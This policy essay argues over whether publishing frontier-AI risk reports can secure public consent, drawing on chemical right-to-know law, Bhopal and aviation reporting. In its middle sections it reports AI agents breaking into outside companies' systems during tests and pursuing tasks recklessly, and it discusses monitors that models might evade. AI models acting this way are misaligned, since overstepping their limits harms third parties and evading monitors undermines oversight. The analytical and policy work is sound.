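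Elections also cannot supply the consent of people who cannot vote in them. Australians did not elect the California legislature, yet the Medicare breach affected them. Defenders of consent by election have no good answer to this, at least for countries that have made no agreement of their own about the risk. Publication would not give Australians a vote in California, but it would give their own government information to act on.

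### Can experts consent for everyone else?

Hardly any airline passengers could follow the technical documents behind flight software, but regulators can audit those documents for them. Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's documentation and outside checking as a model for AI. Perhaps, then, developers could show the evidence to qualified experts, who would consent to the risk on the public's behalf.

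Shrader-Frechette objects that assessing a risk involves three tasks: identifying the hazard, estimating how large it is, and judging whether it is acceptable. Experts know more about the first two. The third depends on values, so experts have no special authority to say whether a thousand deaths in one disaster are worse than a thousand separate deaths, or how much it matters that the victims never agreed to the risk.

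Even estimates of risk depend on disputable choices. For a radiation dose of 10 rads, one model predicted 560 extra cancers per million people, excluding leukaemia and multiple myeloma, and another predicted 10,630. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences saw no reason to prefer either model at low doses. The analyst Herbert Inhaber concluded that solar power was more dangerous than nuclear power, but he had assumed that solar plants would need coal plants as backup and had counted the danger from coal as part of the danger from solar. Coal accounted for 89% of the risk he attributed to one type of solar power. Critics could identify the problem by tracing his method, which they could not have done if he had published only his conclusion.

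Shrader-Frechette goes too far in denying that there is a usable distinction between actual and perceived risk. An uncertain estimate can still be much better than a guess, and she concedes that laypeople typically overestimate the severity of many technological hazards. Her examples are a good reason to publish experts' methods and disagreements, but not a reason to ignore their estimates.

An ethics committee reviews a drug trial before it starts, but each competent patient can still refuse to take part, so the committee's approval adds to the patient's consent rather than replacing it. Individuals can rarely refuse a collective risk like frontier AI, so a body that the public can hold responsible has to decide what risk is acceptable. Experts could examine the raw test data in private and advise that body, provided they published their estimates, their methods and any payments from the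 developer.

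## The case for confidential reporting and its record

Supporters of confidential reporting would give the most sensitive facts about frontier AI to officials, and perhaps to a few vetted experts, and let developers decide what else to publish. They worry that publication could help attackers, give away trade secrets and discourage companies from reporting candidly. Some add that the US Constitution limits what a state can force a company to say.

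California already keeps incident reports confidential under SB 53. The state constitution requires the legislature to give a reason whenever a law limits public access to records, and here the legislators cited public safety. But they also opened the Act with findings that favour openness, including that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. They evidently saw secrecy as an exception that needed a justification.

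### Differential disclosure

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) detail who should receive which information. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind. Under what they call differential disclosure, only governments would learn how a developer builds its models, including the architecture, training methods and computing power. Governments, independent experts and other developers that file their own reports would receive risk assessments and information about dangerous capabilities, safeguards, incidents and near misses. The public would not receive these reports, although developers could continue to publish system cards.

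Safety information is sometimes hard to separate from commercial secrets. A technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard that rivals ought to know about, but it may also make the model more capable, and so be a commercial secret. Kolt and colleagues do not settle where to draw the line.

The proposal also requires officials to keep the information secure, understand it, have the authority and money to act on it, and be independent. In return, they would see full incident records and safety test results, with the underlying code and data. Cal OES gets only short incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, so California has adopted the proposal's secrecy without most of the evidence that would make up for it.

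### Attackers and rivals

The security argument is easy to accept for some facts. A would-be attacker could use a detailed account of a biological weapons test to learn which model gives the best help and which questions get past its safeguards. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report known flaws in training software and the locations of data centres only to governments. Publishing this information could help thieves and seems to offer voters little benefit.

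Many such secrets, however, need to be kept only briefly. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. An AI developer could likewise keep a way around its safeguards confidential until it had fixed the problem. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous has to stay secret indefinitely, because the human body's weaknesses can't be fixed the way a program's can.

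Confidential reports can also leak, and each new recipient gives thieves another target. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and sees developers' private data, described two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but considered both attacks near misses. The risk of theft is a reason to send dangerous details to very few people, but not to hide that an incident happened, since that fact can be published safely and is of little use to a thief.

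The trade secret argument is different, because secrecy here protects the company and only sometimes the public. A developer has less reason to spend heavily on finding a better training method if its rivals can read how it works. Developers also argue that leaked methods could speed up the whole industry and leave less time for safety work. That is a real concern if AI is already advancing too fast, but it is also convenient for developers, since it applies to almost anything a competitor would like to know.

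Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, its suggestion for a law, would let developers redact trade secrets, "confidential business information", and anything whose disclosure would materially compromise public safety or a model's security. Developers would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction, much as SB 53 requires. But SB 53 does not accept confidential business information in general as a reason, and that category is broad enough to cover an unflattering test result. Like SB 53, the proposal gives outsiders no way to challenge a redaction.

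### Candour and the aviation model

Kolt and colleagues list several reasons why a developer might not report candidly. An incident could damage its reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and its rivals might not report their own incidents. A legal duty to disclose safety tests could lead some developers to test less. They suggest removing developers' names from some of the reports sent to competitors and experts, though governments would still know which developer made each report. They also suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part.

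They cite aviation as an industry with well-established reporting. The best-known American scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send NASA a report within ten days and will usually escape a fine or a suspended licence if the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. NASA removes the names before anyone at the regulator sees the report. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have sent in well over a million reports, many about mistakes that nobody else would have noticed.

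This is good evidence that confidentiality can encourage candour, but the scheme is much more open than California's, which will publish yearly totals. NASA publishes the reports, without names, in a database that anyone can search, so a pilot can read how another crew misheard an instruction. When an aircraft crashes, a separate federal board investigates and publishes a report that names the airline. The equivalent for AI would be a public account of each near miss that leaves out the developer's name, and a public investigation of each serious incident that names the developer.

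Aviation's promise of anonymity would also be harder to keep in AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but a handful of frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers might identify a developer from the tests it ran. The incentives also differ, because a pilot who reports a mistake risks a career, while a large developer can afford lawyers and often has employees who know about the incident and might talk.

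### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies as well as people from some compelled speech. Courts apply a lenient test to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers' advertisements to state which costs a losing client might have to pay. They have usually demanded a stronger justification for other compelled statements.

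California has lost two relevant cases in the federal appeals court for the western states. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked parts of a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with content such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the requirement forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. A duty to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe might face the same objection.

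The law at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the same year, required online businesses to assess whether their services could harm children and to give the assessment to the attorney general on request. The assessments were confidential, but the court still held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made businesses give opinions about potential harm. If that reasoning applies to AI, a developer could object to sending its opinions to Cal OES as well as to posting them online. The compelled speech argument therefore supports asking developers for facts instead of opinions more than it supports keeping those facts secret.

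### Chemical trade secrets and worst-case scenarios

Under EPCRA's strict test, companies have claimed trade secrets on only a tiny share of their Toxics Release Inventory forms. The chemical industry had fought the right-to-know provisions but found it could publish almost everything the forms required.

Companies claim much more secrecy when it is easier to get. Drilling companies list the chemicals they use in hydraulic fracturing on a website called FracFocus, under state rules that have often required little justification for withholding one. In 2015 the EPA found that more than 70% of the site's disclosures withheld at least one ingredient as confidential. The comparison with the federal list is not quite fair, because a fracturing fluid is a recipe and most chemicals on that list are ordinary commodities. But the difference is large, and SB 53 is closer to FracFocus, since a developer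 makes its own redactions and need not show officials the redacted text.

The chemical record supports the security argument more strongly. In the late 1990s the EPA planned to put every plant's worst-case scenario online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search a national database for the deadliest target. Congress responded in 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests while the government weighed the risk. Companies had to tell their neighbours about the local dangers at a public meeting or, in some cases, by posting a notice.

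Under the rules that followed in 2000, anyone may go to a federal reading room, show identification, read the scenarios and take notes, but not copy them. A visitor can read the scenarios for plants near home or work, and for ten others a month anywhere in the country. At that rate, reading the scenarios for all 11,500 facilities that now file risk plans would take almost 96 years. The limit therefore hinders an attacker who wants to compare every plant to find the best target more than a resident who needs only the scenario for a nearby refinery.

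This seems a sensible compromise, though nobody can show that it has prevented an attack. But a resident may live hours from the nearest reading room, and a researcher cannot easily compare plants across the country. The restriction was at least narrow, because the rest of each risk plan stayed public.

The EPA has since restricted access to the rest too. In 2024 it opened an online tool for looking up the public parts of risk plans, and in April 2025 it reportedly took the tool down after industry groups complained about security. The tool had never included the worst-case scenarios. Less than a year later, the agency proposed to put basic chemical hazard information online, which makes it hard to believe that such information had been too dangerous to publish.

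### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertiliser depot in West, a town of about 2,800 people in central Texas, and about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) counts 15 deaths and more than 260 injuries. Twelve of the dead were emergency responders. Reuters' *Local planning faulted in Texas fertilizer site explosion* (2016) reports the board's conclusion that the responders had not trained for an emergency at the site and probably did not know that the ammonium nitrate could explode.

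The company had reported up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to the state on its Tier II form for 2012. EPCRA required it to send the same form to the county's local emergency planning committee and the fire department. The committee had no emergency response plan for the depot. The volunteer fire department had not planned or trained for an emergency there, according to The Cullman Times' *Fertilizer stores remain a risk to Texans, government finds*.

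A gap in EPCRA made this more likely. Ammonium nitrate is not classed as an extremely hazardous substance under the Act, so even 270 tons did not trigger emergency planning. The depot also stored ammonia, which is classed as one, so the site should have had an emergency plan anyway.

The Center for Effective Government, a campaign group, later asked why the people who came to fight the fire did not know what was inside, when Congress had passed a law almost three decades earlier to ensure they would. Part of the answer is that a government office can receive a form without anyone using it to plan or train for an emergency. This is a problem for supporters of confidential reporting, who rely on officials to act on what they receive. But the public's right to see the form did not prevent the deaths in West either.

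The public record was more useful after the explosion. The federal Department of Homeland Security ran a confidential programme for securing dangerous chemicals. The depot held far more ammonium nitrate than the programme's reporting threshold but had never reported it. Within days of the explosion, journalists who read the state's Tier II records noticed the discrepancy. If the company had been required to report only to the confidential programme, there might have been no record for them to find.

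In 2014 the office of Texas attorney general Greg Abbott ruled that the state health department could withhold Tier II inventories, because a state anti-terrorism law made information about dangerous chemicals confidential. Abbott said that people could ask the plants what they stored. A parent choosing a school would therefore have to find every nearby plant, ask at each one, and trust the answers. The ruling made it harder for residents to get inventories that they still had a federal right to request under EPCRA.

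Keeping the fertiliser depot's Tier II form secret could have protected people in West, Texas, only from someone who would otherwise have learned about the depot from the form. Federal arson investigators concluded in 2016 that the fire was deliberate, although the Chemical Safety Board had not established how it started. Even if the investigators were right, an arsonist in such a small town would hardly have needed the form to find the depot.

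### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR access to confidential evidence, so METR's reviews are a good test of whether experts with such access can inform the public.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of a model automating AI research. METR had seen non-public material, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Supporters of confidential access hope that reviewers will find weaknesses and tell the public about them, as METR did here.

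Anthropic published a redacted version of its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. They had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

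A careful reader of the public report would therefore have thought too highly of Anthropic's monitoring, because the redactions removed unfavourable information that mattered to the judgement. This does not prove a bad motive, since examples of what a monitor misses could help an attacker, or a model trained on the published text, evade the monitor. But a summary could have disclosed that the examples were unfavourable without explaining how to repeat them.

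Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. To its credit, it did neither, but the public learned of the weakness only because the company made that choice.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the arrangement under more strain. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still tell readers where a redaction had mattered to a conclusion.

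*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report on this point. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

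Both versions may have been accurate, but a reader of the public one could reasonably have imagined a figure of 1.3. The difference matters if a speed-up is supposed to trigger a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

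The public sometimes learns more from private access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The terms have also improved. Since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and no state law yet in force would require another developer to do the same.

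### When officials ask

Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that METR is a nonprofit and that their proposal concerns governments. But when Britain's Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment in November 2026, the company refused. Its head of UK and Ireland wrote in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off.

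The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still share it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, because fear of competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but justifies keeping it from a committee only if the committee is likely to leak it. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, but White did not give that as a reason in the letter.

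A parliamentary committee is not a safety regulator. Anthropic does work with the British government's AI Security Institute, but that work is also voluntary. In September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). That month, another committee chair wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

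Governments can also be secretive about their own part. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August but decided not to release it. There may be good reasons to hide individual test questions, since a developer could otherwise train its model to answer them. But if the whole framework is secret, voters cannot tell whether officials are looking for the right dangers or have found any.

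### What companies disclosed voluntarily

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence for leaving publication to companies. OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face although California did not require a report. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. It published a fourth case in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Both companies disclosed embarrassing facts without a promise of anonymity, which shows that fear of bad publicity does not always stop a company from being candid.

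The fourth case also shows the limits of this. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for intrusions before its July announcement, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material to share with METR. One recorded an intrusion from January, so the public learned of it about eight months after it happened. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

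Anthropic seems to have acted in good faith, but it might not have found the fourth intrusion when it did if an outside evaluator had not been due to receive the files. A less careful developer could disclose three intrusions, receive praise for its openness, and never look for the rest.

Companies also choose how to explain what they disclose. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration that had connected the tests to the internet, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Members of Congress who had only the letter would have had the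 wrong impression. Published transcripts, or at least detailed summaries, let outsiders test the company's explanation.

### What each side would publish

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because facts called "sensitive" are kept secret for different reasons. Some could help an attacker, some could help a competitor, and some would only embarrass the developer.

| Kind of fact | Examples | Under public disclosure | Under confidential reporting |
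|---|---|---|---|
| Could aid misuse | Answers from a weapons test; a working way round a safeguard; how the developer guards its model weights | The general finding and how serious it is; details of a flaw only after a fix; no weapons instructions | Whatever the developer thinks safe; the details go to selected officials and vetted experts |
| Commercially sensitive | Training methods; computing power; test scores of unreleased models | Conclusions that bear on risk, such as how much AI speeds up research, without the methods | Whatever the developer chooses; the details go to governments only |
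| Embarrassing | An intrusion into another company's systems; a monitor that failed; an outside review that found a weak argument | A prompt summary that names the developer | Yearly totals or anonymised accounts; officials learn the names |

The case for confidentiality is strongest for information about a model's ability to help make biological weapons. Almost no one who wants public disclosure would publish a recipe for a pathogen, so the dispute is over general findings. A developer might object that even admitting its model can help with a biological weapon will attract people who want to build one. But developers already publish such warnings in system cards, and hospitals and governments need them to prepare.

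In the second row, a lot depends on how much a conclusion reveals. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its estimate that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. This gave the public important information without showing rivals how to match that rate. Developers could publish many more conclusions of this kind. When evidence is harder to separate from the method, the best available substitute for publication is probably a confidential reader with a right to disagree in public.

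The case for confidential reporting is weakest in the third row. Once a developer has fixed the problem and warned the victims, publishing an account of an intrusion does little to help attackers. Encouraging candour is a better reason for secrecy, but aviation protects candour by publishing anonymous accounts of near misses, and it still names the airline after a crash. California makes its AI incident reports confidential without drawing these distinctions, so a report that would only embarrass the developer gets the same protection as one that describes how to steal a model.

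Many facts belong in more than one row. The examples that Anthropic withheld from its August report might have helped somebody evade its monitors, and they were also embarrassing. If the developer alone decides which row applies, it will be tempted to choose the one that keeps the fact secret. Like EPCRA, an AI law could require the developer to send each redacted passage, with the reasons for redacting it, to an official who can reject the claim of secrecy.

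## The case that disclosure alone cannot secure consent

Suppose California published every incident report it receives from AI developers. A nurse in Fresno who read about an agent breaking into hospital computers could complain to the developer, write to her legislator or stop using the product, but she could not stop the developer from running the agent again. Some critics of disclosure laws would say the state had notified her of the risk without getting her consent. Similarly, a gas company that writes to residents to say it will dig up their road has informed them, but they have not agreed to the work.

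People who hold this view can accept that hiding important facts voids consent, but they add that publishing those facts does not create consent if the reader has no power to refuse.

### Jasanoff on Bhopal

Jasanoff (1988), in *The Bhopal disaster and the right to know*, came close to this view two years after EPCRA became law. She asked how far gaps in knowledge or failures of communication explained the disaster. She argued for going beyond the laws of the time by giving more people a right to hazard information, requiring more people to disclose it or produce it where it was missing, and including estimates of how likely an accident was.

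But she did not think better information would be enough. She concluded that knowledge is meaningful only if it comes with the power to act preventively. People with a right to know should therefore take part in decisions about importing a technology while the country can still choose one that suits its technical and cultural circumstances.

At Bhopal, Union Carbide's technicians understood the hazards, and the company had most of the power to act on that knowledge. It could have removed the hazards, whereas residents could neither understand nor remove them. By the time Keswani published his warning, the bulk tanks were in place, so a resident who objected would have been asking the company to abandon equipment it had already paid for. The EU's consultations on new plants address Jasanoff's point about timing, but the authority still makes the decision.

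### Why a patient can refuse and a neighbour cannot

In medicine, one person without expertise can veto a treatment even if many others want it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). The veto is workable because a surgeon usually operates on one body at a time. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and other technologies.

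If every neighbour of a chemical plant had a veto, as a patient does, one person could block the plant, which is van de Poel's objection. It would also be hard to decide who should have a veto, because the wind determines who is at risk from a gas cloud. And people who are asked for consent can only accept or reject a finished proposal. Neighbours of the Bhopal plant might have wanted the factory and its jobs, but with the methyl isocyanate stored in small containers. A yes-or-no question about the bulk tanks would not have let them say so.

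In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher O'Neill argues that individual consent is useless for choosing public health policies, because these policies have to be the same for everyone. A city can't adjust the purity of its water to each household's wishes. Many waterworks store chlorine, so a household that could veto the chlorine tank would also decide what its neighbours drink. Refusal can also put others at risk. Some British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and relied on other people's vaccinated children to protect their own. As more parents refused, that protection weakened, including for babies too young for the vaccine.

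O'Neill still thinks consent matters, because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person who gives it. As practical safeguards, she proposes letting patients get more information whenever they ask and withdraw their consent wherever possible. Together these give patients something close to a veto.

A right to know gives people information about a risk, but not the power to refuse it. EPCRA provides that information fairly well to a neighbour who wants to read a data sheet. O'Neill points out that prisoners, soldiers and dependent people may understand a proposal perfectly and still be unable to refuse it, which undermines any "consent" they give. A well-informed tenant beside a chemical plant can be in much the same position.

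Consent also covers less than people tend to assume. At Alder Hey, a British hospital, some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks their objection was logically correct, even though organs are made of tissue. Likewise, a town that welcomed a pesticide factory has not thereby agreed to 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, and someone who welcomed chatbots in 2023 has not agreed to agents that can break into other companies' servers.

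Silence does not show consent either. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), O'Neill observes that people may fail to protest because they have not noticed what is happening, or because they know that dissent can have bad consequences for them. She doubts that more information would solve the problem, since there is already more fine print than anyone has time to read. Her objection applies to proposals to fix every failure of disclosure with a longer form.

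### Majorities, assemblies, payments and hearings

If individual vetoes are impractical, a group could decide by majority, but a majority can accept a danger that falls mainly on the minority. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a mathematical study of collective consent, suggests a partial remedy. Voters report how much they value each option and which options they find acceptable. An option that only a few voters accept should not receive society's consent. The procedure removes such options as indefensible and leaves society to choose among the rest.

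A town could require more than a majority. Suppose 100 households vote on how a plant should store MIC. Fifty-five prefer a bulk tank because they think it will protect jobs, and the other 45 find it unacceptable. A majority vote would approve the tank. If the town first ruled out any option that fewer than 70 households accepted, it would reject the tank but keep the option of small drums, which 90 households accept. This is fairer to the people most worried about the tank, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and the ten households that reject the drums may still get them.

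A small representative body could also study the question. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes having assemblies decide what personal data companies may collect, rather than asking each user to click on a notice. It concedes that an assembly can override individual choice, takes time, and may attract companies that want to influence it. It suggests letting individuals opt out of the assembly's decision. That could work for data, because a company can leave one person's records alone, but individuals cannot opt out of a risk such as a pandemic.

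The study also discusses using an AI moderator to make assemblies cheaper. An assembly deciding whether to approve a frontier model would have good reason to prefer a human moderator.

Compensation can make a risk fairer only if people also have a real choice about accepting it. A settlement paid after a disaster, like Union Carbide's, is not evidence that anyone agreed to the risk beforehand. Offering payment in advance may persuade people who badly need the money to accept a danger that richer people would refuse.

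Sweden dealt with this problem unusually well when it chose a site for spent nuclear fuel. In 2009 the nuclear industry promised development money to both candidate towns, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, with three-quarters going to the town that did not get the repository. The host town also had a veto, which the national government could override only in exceptional cases. Östhammar's council voted to accept the repository in 2020, though some residents opposed it. This is probably as close to informed consent as a town can get, because an elected body had years to study the risk, could refuse, and stood to receive the smaller share of the money if it agreed.

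A right to be heard is the weakest substitute for consent. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Including local stakeholder participation in the regulatory mission* (2025) says that the authority cannot delegate responsibility for supervising safety, but that it makes better decisions when the people concerned have insight into its work and influence on it. That is a good reason to hold hearings, but a better decision can still be one to which those people have not consented.

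Even the improvement in quality is uncertain. Jasanoff argues in *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that more knowledge and more voices do not automatically show anyone how to act, and often produce discord. People can leave a hearing better informed but disagreeing more than before, and an official still has to make the decision.

### People who know about a hazard and cannot leave

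When residents have no collective power to refuse a chemical risk, their main way to avoid it is to move, which depends on money. The gas at Bhopal spread over some of the city's poorest areas, as Jasanoff recalls in *Bhopal's Trials of Knowledge and Ignorance*.

Imagine that a dentist and a cleaner read the same Tier II form about the plant at the end of their street. The dentist sells his house, perhaps at a loss, and buys another across town. The cleaner rents on that street because she can't afford to rent anywhere else. Both know about the hazard, but only the dentist could refuse it. If the cleaner owned her home, the form might even leave her worse off, because buyers could read it too.

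Something like this happened in Diamond, a Black neighbourhood of four streets in Norco, Louisiana, that lay between a Shell chemical plant and an oil refinery. In 1973 gas from a Shell pipeline exploded and killed two residents, and in 1988 an explosion at the refinery killed seven workers. People in Diamond did not need a government database to know that they lived somewhere dangerous. Many wanted to leave but could not sell their homes for enough to buy another elsewhere. They campaigned for years for Shell to buy them out, and took their own air samples with home-made equipment. In 2002 Shell agreed to offer to buy every home in the neighbourhood.

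Information helped, since the air samples gave residents evidence to use against the company. But residents won a chance to leave only 29 years after the first explosion, and they did not get a say in how the plant operated.

People also differ in how well they can use what companies publish. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. The paper recommends writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. This would help the cleaner understand her Tier II form, but it would not help her afford a flat somewhere safer.

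### Nobody can move away from frontier AI

With frontier AI, the dentist is not much better off than the cleaner, because neither can refuse the risk by moving. Nobody can buy a house out of range of an engineered pathogen or an attack on the power grid. Wealth still buys some protection, since a rich hospital can pay for better computer security and a rich country can stockpile vaccines.

Customers also cannot refuse the risk by switching products. Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure puts pressure on companies only when buyers have meaningful alternatives, and they doubt that such alternatives exist when developers all train on as much of the internet as possible. Switching helps even less with catastrophic risk, because a customer who leaves one developer for a more careful one remains exposed to the first developer's models.

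A chemical plant needs a site, which gives a town or planning authority a chance to object. California and Illinois bar new local rules on catastrophic AI risk. There are reasons for this, since hundreds of conflicting town rules would be unworkable and a model's effects extend beyond any one town. But neither state replaced local decisions with a state body that could refuse a model.

Developers decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting these limits without democratic deliberation, whereas democratic institutions helped shape the management of nuclear risk even during the Cold War. The comparison may be too generous to the nuclear industry, since much of its early history was secret. But the criticism of AI is fair, and it still applies under SB 53.

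The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. This is a power to refuse, but it would do little about a model that a San Francisco company used only internally.

Jasanoff wanted people in an importing country to have a say before a dangerous technology arrived. India could have refused Union Carbide a licence for the Bhopal plant, but no government can refuse a licence to a model that harms its citizens from abroad, where developers trained it. Suing afterwards may not work either. When India sued Union Carbide in the United States, American courts sent the claims back to India.

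Consent should also be revocable. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on citizens' ability to revoke their consent, and calls for a way for members of the public to raise problems together after an AI system is in use. Revocation is feasible while a model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off, but not once the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone may have a copy. Withdrawing consent at that point would not undo the release, just as a surgeon, in O'Neill's example, cannot put back an appendix. A public body that wanted a say over published weights would therefore need it before release.

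### Transparency washing

A company may benefit from looking open even when people cannot refuse what it does. In *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age*, Zalnieriute (2021) examines transparency initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook and argues that focusing on transparency diverts attention from the power of technology companies and from what the law should require of them. The public ends up debating procedural details that are unlikely to make much difference.

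In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues make a similar complaint about legislators, calling transparency a "half measure" that can create an illusion of protection. Drawing on work by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, they point out that seeing inside a system does not give anyone the power to govern it, and that a company can hide damaging facts by publishing too much. They want binding duties of care, rules on design and outright bans on the most dangerous uses. They also want legislators to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all.

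California's recent history gives some support to the charge that disclosure takes the place of limits. The vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. SB 53 contains no such prohibition. If a developer's transparency report disclosed an alarming new ability, it would require the developer only to follow its own framework.

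But this does not show that disclosure prevented the limit. The governor had already vetoed SB 1047, and the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law. The charge would be stronger if legislators had been ready to pass a limit and dropped it because companies offered to publish more.

Transparency washing is easier when nobody checks what companies publish. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning, because reformers often propose "nutrition labels" for AI. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The responsible agencies later stopped doing random checks. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

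California's separate law on AI training data has a similar weakness. It assigns no agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues expect penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. Vague questions also make it easier to give empty answers. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* criticises the code's open text boxes, where a developer could satisfy a request for a "general description" of its data while revealing very little.

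Companies can also overwarn. After the United States required labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the lower risk of a penalty for over-reporting. A developer could similarly list every imaginable danger in a system card, leaving readers unable to tell which ones worried its staff.

Bommasani and colleagues take the charge seriously. In response, they favor publication over private reports and say governments should have a concrete plan for basing decisions on what they learn. The plan is the more useful suggestion. A law could make disclosure trigger a limit. For example, once a developer reports that a model has a certain ability, it could be required to stop using the model internally until an official has approved its safeguards.

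### From toxic air data to binding limits

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act show that disclosure can lead to emission limits. The first national figures from the Toxics Release Inventory became public in 1989. The EPA's summary of the amendments cites right-to-know data showing that more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants were entering the air each year. Under the previous law, the agency had regulated only seven such pollutants in two decades. In the amendments, Congress listed 189 pollutants and told the EPA to set emission standards for the industries that released them.

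The Toxics Release Inventory was one of several causes of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Congress had been debating toxic air pollution since Bhopal, and the amendments also dealt with acid rain and smog, which had their own supporters. But in 1989 the inventory provided the first national total based on companies' own reports, and industry could hardly dismiss figures it had supplied. Residents still had no veto over a particular plant, but a legislature they could vote out had put legal limits on toxic emissions.

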